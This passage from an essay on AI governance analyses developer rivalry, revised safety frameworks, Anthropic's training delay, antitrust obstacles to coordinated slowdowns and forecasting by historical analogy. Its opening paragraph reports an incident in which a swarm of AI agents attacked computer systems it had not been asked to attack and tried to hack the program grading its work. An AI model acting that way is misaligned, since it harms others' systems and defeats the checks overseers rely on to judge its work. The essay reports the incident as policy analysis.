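Rivalry also gives companies a reason to expose each other. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was an incident at his main competitor, OpenAI, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems it had not been asked to attack and tried to hack the program grading its work. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened at Anthropic. When the government pulled Anthropic's models in June, the company likewise defended itself by showing that other models could do the same thing. Regulators can learn a good deal from such quarrels, which also make a united campaign for weak rules much harder to organize.

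However, disputes among developers help the regulator less than one might expect. Like Nasdaq's dealers, developers might all keep quiet about a lenient test that suited them. And if one company wants strict federal rules, another wants mild ones and a third wants none, Congress can easily pass nothing, which is what the third company wanted.

Developers and their suppliers are also split. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call within a day, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia had just opposed slowing down. Nvidia sells chips to all the competing developers, so it profits from a fast race whoever wins.

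The political communication scholar Dave Karpf accepts that the race among AI developers is dangerous and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, may be sincere, but thinks this is no reason to let developers regulate themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei had compared the outside evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. In a newsletter on the same subject, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf answers that bank supervisors matter only because governments back them with serious penalties. An evaluator working inside a company can discover that it has broken its promise but can't force it to comply.

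### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers' own safety policies make allowances for competition. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions limit the adjustments OpenAI can make, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

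Anthropic went further in early 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the new version of its policy dropped a commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough. The new version also turned some demanding measures, including a very high level of security against theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic did not lower its existing protections, began publishing overall risk assessments, and promised to match a competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at similar cost. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic no longer has to pause if it believes it isn't ahead of its competitors. The version in force from July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors".

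PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused and others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This reasoning holds if the competitors would carry on regardless, but it is weaker if they are cutting corners mainly because they fear Anthropic, as in the two-team example, where a single careful team reduced the danger a lot. Anthropic also had a financial interest in this conclusion, because keeping its promise would have meant risking its revenue.

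Thomas takes the change as proof that competition left Anthropic no choice, and adds that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety tests before release. That claim about Anthropic is too strong, since the company has given up business on other occasions, including its contract with the Pentagon. But the change shows that a company can abandon a voluntary promise when keeping it would hurt the company most.

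California punishes a developer for violating its own published framework, so a developer could protect itself from penalties by writing a clause about competitors into that framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, draws on its Preparedness Framework. Because OpenAI may relax the Preparedness Framework if a rival behaves badly, it could then lower its safeguards without breaking its word or, perhaps, the law. A statute that set a fixed minimum for safeguards would close this gap.

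### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January instead of November to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its trained parameters. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the announcement the same day. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", as quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

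As an experiment, Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, to stop AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can follow.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both steps. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supported the direction but estimated that the training delay would have a very small effect, because research would continue while the big training run was on hold. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's model to study the waiting periods.

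| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

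The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers observe one for every new AI model. The periods gain little time because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All the figures come from one model of AI progress with wide uncertainty, so their rough agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Lifland also thinks this model of progress somewhat understates the effect of the training delay.

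Even so, Amodei's company has done far less than he wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already compared Amodei's proposals to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided after seeing the 14 days that he should have said 85 rather than 50.

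A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one training run and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Outsiders can't yet rule this out. If the delay is real, a leading developer gave up several weeks although no law or accident forced it to, which a company in a pure race to the bottom would not do. The length of the delay fits the race model better, since a company with rivals a few months behind can delay for weeks without losing its lead, but not for years.

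### Agreeing to slow down

American antitrust law makes it risky for developers to agree to slow down together, which is the obvious remedy if none of them can slow down much alone. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and an agreement to release products more slowly looks much like an agreement to limit output. In a 1978 Supreme Court case, an engineers' society defended its ban on price competition among members by arguing that cheap engineering might be dangerous. The Court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. Courts could reject AI developers' claim that racing is dangerous for the same reason.

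On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Similar behaviour doesn't prove an agreement, since a company may independently decide to copy a rival's policy. But Altman's promise to do the same, made within a day, is the kind of statement a plaintiff would quote as evidence of an agreement.

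Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support", and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about a waiver in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Caution about safety agreements between competitors has a good historical basis. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of delaying pollution-control technology under cover of an agreement to share it. The companies settled without admitting this. An agreement that sounds public-spirited can stop each company from trying to be the first with a better safeguard. AI developers could agree on minimum tests while leaving each company free to do more, and a court or regulator would want to see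 that freedom stated in writing.

The law also steers companies towards the government. Competitors can legally lobby for a statute together, and obeying it doesn't count as conspiring. A self-regulatory organization that Congress creates can have the same protection. So a developer that sincerely wants everyone to slow down has to ask for regulation, just as one that wants a cartel would. On Kolko's account, the railroads also turned to Washington after their private agreements to hold up rates kept collapsing.

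A slowdown could benefit the leading developers in the same way, because they would spend less on training and keep selling the models they have. But unlike a rate agreement, it would also let smaller companies catch up, unless the rule stopped them too. Critics should therefore check whom a slowdown would bind, because a limit on the few most capable models threatens competition much less than a limit on everyone who might build one.

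### Companies outside the agreements

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the declaration sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing warnings is useful even in a small group, but the missing signatures matter more for competition because the signatories still have to worry about falling behind Google.

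The White House accord of September covers more of the American competitors, including Google and Meta. But Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, stresses that it creates no legally binding rules, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Such an agreement does little to reduce the pressure that the 1,386 employees described.

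Open-weight models limit what any such agreement can achieve. Erick Erickson's column on AI and regulatory capture, most of which he says Anthropic's Claude wrote, puts Meta's open models about four months behind the best closed ones. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. By these estimates, if the leading developers hold back a dangerous ability, others could offer it within a year, and perhaps much sooner.

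A delay of a few months can still help, because software companies can use it to fix the flaws that a new model finds before attackers have a similar model. But the time gained shrinks if the leading developers slow down and their followers don't. Lifland concludes that making the risk very low would take many years of slower progress, and that the United States would therefore need a deal with China. Amodei rejects a general pause and places more hope in what developers and democratic governments can do first.

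### The speed of AI and the speed of law

Regulators have always worked more slowly than engineers, but the gap is now unusually large. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

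Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, to take effect in January 2028. If the trend held, the length of the tasks that models can do would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours today to about five months of full-time work for a person. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026.

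In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The comparison fits ordinary statutes and agency rules, but governments can act quickly once they are frightened. Congress passed the second steamboat law 33 days after a disaster, and the Commerce Department had Anthropic's models offline three days after their release. Governments find it much harder to write a good rule in advance and keep it up to date.

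Some rules also stay useful longer than others. A threshold measured in computing operations can become obsolete in a couple of years as developers learn to get more capability from less computing. A duty to test each new model for dangerous abilities still makes sense when the abilities change, as long as someone can update the tests. Thomas points out that the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization can put minor rule changes into effect at once. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC has the same time to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. An AI regulator with similar powers would still be slower than the companies, but it could revise a test between generations of models.

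### The case for treating it as an ordinary market

One objection is that this makes normal competition sound sinister. Every industry has companies that fear losing customers to a faster rival, and customers usually benefit from that competition. Businesses don't want an AI agent that deletes their files, so developers have commercial reasons to make their models reliable. Companies compete on safety when buyers can see it. For example, the American government has published crash-test results since 1979, and carmakers advertise the good ones.

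The AI market also doesn't look much like a race with a single winner. The leading developers have stayed within months of each other for years, and several of them earn large revenues. If second place pays well, developers gain less by cutting corners than Armstrong and colleagues assumed. On this view, governments should enforce antitrust law, make companies pay for the harm they cause, and distrust any group of competitors that asks for permission to slow down.

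This is persuasive for harms to customers but much weaker for harms to other people. If an attacker uses an AI model to break into a hospital's systems, the developer loses no sale, because the hospital was never its customer. Liability is supposed to make up for this, but a company can't pay more than it owns. Thomas argues that developers will therefore discount the worst disasters, since they would be bankrupt anyway. Amodei also thinks that liability alone can't ensure safety.

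The lack of a single winner so far is also less reassuring than it looks, because in the race model safety is lowest when companies are close together. The prize for winning may be growing too. Amodei's other reason for wanting to slow down was that, since about the summer of 2026, AI had been speeding up the development of better AI. If that continues, a lead of a few months could become very hard for others to close. Nobody knows whether it will continue, and anyone who doubts it has good reason to find the market view more convincing.

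American aviation offers some support to both sides. After Congress deregulated the airline market in 1978, carriers competed on fares and several well-known ones went bankrupt, yet flying kept getting safer. Airlines had commercial reasons to avoid crashes, and they all had to meet the same federal safety standards, so none could win passengers by skipping inspections. AI developers also compete and have some of the same commercial incentive to be safe, but there is no common standard they must all meet before releasing a model.

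## How well past industries predict the governance of AI

People can cite aviation for opposite forecasts about AI. Someone who expects rules to protect the largest companies can point to the board that kept new airlines out for forty years, and someone who expects effective safety rules can point to how much safer flying became over the same period. Both are right about aviation, so we can't predict from its history alone which course AI will take.

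A past case chosen because it fits a forecast only illustrates that forecast. To predict from past cases, a forecaster has to choose them before looking at how they turned out and include the failures along with the successes. The forecast must also be one that events could contradict, such as "No federal agency will be able to block the release of an AI model before 2029." A forecast that "industry will influence the rules" can hardly turn out wrong, because industry always has some influence.

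### Forecasting from a reference class

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes a small team, including the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, that was designing a course for Israeli high schools. When Kahneman asked how long the proposal would take, the team's guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked an experienced member to think of similar teams. The member recalled that about 40 percent of them had given up and that the others had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years.

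Those earlier teams are a reference class, a set of past cases used as the basis for a forecast. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes how planners can use one. They choose a class of past projects, record how all of them turned out, guess where the new project will fall in that range, and check how well such guesses have matched results before. If the guesses have been poor, the forecast should stay close to the average:

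forecast = average + r × (guess − average)

Suppose twenty industries took an average of 12 years to get from the first serious warning to a binding safety rule, and an expert guesses that AI will take 4. If the correlation between past guesses and outcomes is 0.3, the forecast is 12 + 0.3 × (4 − 12), or 9.6 years.

Finding the twenty industries is much harder than doing the arithmetic. *Delusion and Deception* calls collecting good data the hardest and slowest part of the method, even for construction projects, which are far more alike than railroads and drug makers. It also concedes that the method can miss extreme outcomes that have no precedent. People who expect such an outcome from AI have some reason to give the average less weight.

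### Two lists of industries

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) uses examples from aviation, drugs and financial auditing to support its proposal for outside evaluation of AI, and concludes that independent oversight is standard practice in high-risk industries. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) makes a similar argument from drugs and aviation, and says that regulation contributed to a more than 1,000-fold improvement in aviation safety. That is probably true, but engines, radar and pilot training also improved, and the figure doesn't separate their effects from those of regulation. Langlois and colleagues tried to separate such effects for steamboat boilers.

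Another writer could list tobacco, leaded petrol and social media, and conclude that industries delay strict rules for decades. If we count each case as a success or a failure, regulation succeeds in all three cases on the first list and in none on this one. Combining the lists gives a success rate of 50 percent, but that is no better as an estimate for AI, because the writers chose all six cases for their outcomes.

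What an industry's history shows also depends on the period examined. American drug law was failing in 1936 and working fairly well by 1965. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), industry leaders championed the first federal aviation law, in 1926, because they believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without safety standards. The government then tightened those standards considerably after a crash over the Grand Canyon in 1956. The early law fits the theory that companies seek regulation, while the later changes fit the theory that disasters lead to reform. It is therefore better to compare single rules in a single decade than whole industries.

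In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) complained that researchers had mostly relied on instinct to pick cases to compare with AI, and tried to search systematically instead. They scored American federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules, the share of staff with doctorates, and large fines against major companies. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the Federal Reserve's score.

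This is a fairer way to choose cases, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues used it to help people design an AI regulator, and they warn readers not to treat a high score as an endorsement. They searched for agencies that regulate intensively, so they could not find the decades when cigarettes had almost no federal regulator. Estimating how likely a strong regulator is would also require looking at industries that never got one.

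### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

The best evidence on whether analogies improve forecasts comes from *Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007). Green and Armstrong emailed experts short, disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover of a telephone company, and a confrontation between two countries over a dam. Each description came with three to six possible outcomes.

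Some experts chose the outcome they expected. Others listed similar conflicts, rated how similar each was on a scale from 0 to 10, and matched each one's result to one of the possible outcomes. The researchers used the outcome matched to the conflict an expert rated most similar as that expert's forecast. The next table also includes students from a related study, which INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* summarizes.

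| Forecast | Correct |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Undergraduates without a method | 29% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Experts using structured analogies | 46% |
| Those who thought of only one analogy | 38% |
| Those who thought of two or more | 56% |
| Those who thought of two or more and knew the closest one at first hand | 60% |

The experts did worse when they overruled their own analogies. Of the 22 forecasts that contradicted the analogies an expert had just listed, 25 percent were right, while the researchers' rule would have been right 45 percent of the time. Long experience in managing conflicts didn't help either.

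These results are encouraging but uncertain. They cover only eight conflicts, and the researchers did not assign experts to the methods at random, so experts who could think of several analogies may simply have been better forecasters. In the takeover, structured analogies were right only 8 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Each expert was also predicting how one dispute would end, which is much easier to define than how governments will control an industry over ten years.

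Still, the experiments support thinking of a second and third case before drawing a conclusion from the first, which takes little effort. Green and Armstrong describe how American officials approved an oil refinery in Maine after comparing the site with a single port, Milford Haven in Wales. Critics objected that the Welsh port had not operated long enough to show it was safe. In 1996 a tanker ran aground near the port and spilled 70,000 tonnes of oil.

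### What researchers have taken from nuclear history

Nuclear technology is probably the most popular comparison for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from the comparison and sorts them into four problem areas.

One group of researchers studies the early years of nuclear technology. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, used Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project to argue against leaving AI safety work until just before the most powerful systems arrive, because even with that level of secrecy, rivals would be too close behind to leave much time. A second group adapts ideas from international security, such as deterrence. A third considers treaties and institutions, especially an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Most of these works stress that software is much harder to inspect than uranium. The newest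 group studies safety regulation within countries, including inspections, liability and incident reports.

Hatz concludes that comparing AI with nuclear technology is useful even though the two differ greatly. Researchers can take concepts from it for thinking about rivalry between states, learn from plans that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. This is a reasonable defence, but none of those uses requires the comparison to predict anything. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations, so the review mostly shows what people think governments should do. Hatz repeats some researchers' warning that nuclear history is a single case.

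Hatz finds the literature on domestic regulation quite optimistic about adapting proven methods to AI. US nuclear regulation before 1974 gives less reason for optimism. The Atomic Energy Commission had expert staff and strong legal powers, but still kept its worst accident estimates from the public. A researcher who starts with the separate safety regulator that replaced it will find a better model.

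Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that analogies themselves are the problem, because treating AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure brings in a different set of rules each time. American law similarly treats Bitcoin as property for tax and as a commodity for trading. They would rather treat some AI systems as a new kind of actor in society, alongside people, companies and the state. Their criticism explains why the rules overlap, but the new category has no history on which to base a forecast.

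### RAND's four cases

Vermeer's 2024 report for the research organization RAND compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these cases because influential people were already proposing to copy their governance and because they differ from one another, so they aren't a random sample. But the report makes conditional claims, which are more useful for prediction than a judgment about which case AI resembles overall.

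If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on physical goods that governments can control, Vermeer thinks something like nuclear governance could work. If the risks are minimal, the private standards bodies that run the internet are a better model. If AI is dangerous but cheap to develop, governments should build shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, and learn from how badly encryption controls went. Training a frontier model in 2026 fits the first case. An open-weight model with similar abilities, released some months later, is closer to the third, so the same dangerous ability could need two kinds of governance within a year.

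The genetic engineering case also bears on whether AI developers can slow down together. In the 1970s, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating microbes that could cause cancer. Researchers everywhere observed the pause. In 1975, about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work. Agreement was much weaker by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited in violation of his country's regulations.

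Vermeer attributed the earlier success to a small community with a narrow set of technical questions. The later dispute involved ethics, more people and more money. AI developers have even more money at stake, and they disagree about how serious the risks are. Vermeer therefore judged that a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks.

### AI beside five older industries

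The entries in the next table are rough judgements about the period in which each industry's main rules took shape.

| Industry | Number of firms | Visibility of harm | Scarce physical input | Military value | Speed of change | Public attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, 1938–78 | 11 to 16 large carriers | Crashes obvious, excess fares hidden | None | Some | Years | Low until the mid-1970s |
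| Drugs, 1938–62 | Many | Often within days or months | None | Little | Years | High after disasters |
| Tobacco, 1953–98 | About six large | After decades | None | Little | Slow | High from 1964 |
| Nuclear power, 1954–74 | A few reactor makers | Accidents rare, radiation invisible | Uranium | Very high | Years | Low until about 1970 |
| Finance, 1990–2008 | Thousands of brokerages, three main rating agencies | Losses sudden, causes hidden | None | Little | Months to years | High only in crises |
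| Frontier AI, 2023–26 | A handful | Cyberattacks often visible, other harms less so | Advanced chips, for training | High | Months | High |

AI does not closely match any of the older industries. It has few leading companies, like tobacco, and great military value, like nuclear power, but it changes much faster than either. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that this speed keeps changing what tests before release need to cover. It adds that people disagree more about what to measure in an AI system than in a drug trial or an aircraft inspection.

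Even examples within the same row differ widely. *The Watchtower Imperative* uses company audits as its example from finance. *Beyond Training* (2026) prefers the rules against money laundering, under which banks check their customers and report suspicious payments, because AI companies could monitor the use of their models in a similar way. Governments built up those rules over thirty years in more than 200 jurisdictions, so they are an encouraging model only if AI governance can take that long to develop. Credit ratings are also part of finance, but they failed badly.

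The table can't show which feature matters most. Even if each of the six features had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and five industries can cover at most five of them. Someone who thinks military value is decisive will predict that AI follows nuclear power, while someone who thinks the number of companies is decisive will look to airlines or tobacco. Their choice of weights would determine their conclusion, as the earlier writers' choice of list determined theirs.

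### How predictions from 2023 and 2024 have fared

Predictions with a known date avoid some of these problems, because they were made before anyone knew the outcome. Few included a deadline, so it is fairest to judge them by what a reader at the time would have expected to see by the end of 2026.

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen forecast that AI rules would protect the largest companies, writing that "the problem with the Bootleggers is that they win" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later he described a barrier to entry that would require every AI company to have "fleets of lawyers" (Fortune, 2023). But the state laws exempt small companies from their heavier duties, and nobody needs a federal licence to build a model. His forecast was therefore wrong as of 2026, though a future law could still make it true.

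Good predictions of weak rules are harder to find. A witness who testified beside Sam Altman in the Senate in 2023 later wrote in Communications of the ACM that companies setting their own rules were unlikely to achieve good results, which is too vague to score. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 were clearer. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. They were largely right about the result in the United States, though it is still unproven that industry influence caused it. There is no federal safety statute, and California mainly holds developers to frameworks they write themselves.

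Supporters of effective regulation mostly wrote about what governments should do. The closest they came to a forecast was in April 2024, when Anderson-Samways and colleagues assumed that governments were starting to move quickly and would need to know how to set up a comprehensive AI regulator. Congress has not moved quickly. But it is too early to say whether such regulators will work, because New York's office does not open until January 2027 and the EU has been able to fine the developers of general-purpose models only since August.

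Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the clearest dates in *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that Washington's mood would turn sombre about now and that a government project would be under way by 2028 at the latest. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 fits the predicted change of mood, but there is no project yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found in May that the leading developers had not merged and that Congress had not appropriated trillions for the effort. In June a scorecard on the essay, also called *Situational Awareness* (2026), marked the project "Open". Both the scorecard and an earlier evaluation, *How did Leopold do?* (2026), relied heavily on AI for their research, but the absence of a project is easy to confirm.

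Vermeer's forecast about a moratorium is the best one to score for the race among developers.

| View | Prediction | What it implied for 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules protect the largest companies | Andreessen, June 2023 | Laws that keep small companies out | Refuted so far |
| Rules stay weak | Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues, early 2024 | Weak American rules or none | Borne out, but the cause is unproven |
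| Capture can be prevented | Anderson-Samways and colleagues, April 2024 | Governments setting up capable AI regulators | Undecided |
| National security takes over | Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Alarm in Washington, perhaps the start of a national project | Undecided; the alarm has come, the project has not |
| The race continues | Vermeer, 2024 | No general pause in AI research | Borne out |

Choosing other predictions would have produced different results. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, warned that a few companies would control AI if regulation destroyed open-source development, according to DailyAI. Regulation hasn't destroyed it, so the warning remains untested. Aschenbrenner also expected open-source AI to fade. The June scorecard marked that "Wrong" because the best Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the leading closed ones.

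Both predictions that came true were that governments or companies would do little. Policy stayed the same on most of the issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed, so someone with no theory of capture could have got both right by assuming that most proposals fail. Vermeer's forecast was especially easy to get right, because developers had already ignored a public call for a pause in 2023.

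A better test would ask supporters of each view for probabilities on the same events before the next Congress votes. They could estimate the chance that, by the end of 2028, a federal law will require developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, and the chance that federal law will override the state safety laws without setting stricter duties of its own. Forecasters often score such estimates by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event didn't happen, someone who gave it 80 percent would get a penalty of 0.64, and someone who gave it 30 percent would get 0.09. Over a few dozen questions, the penalties would start to show whose reading of history was most useful.
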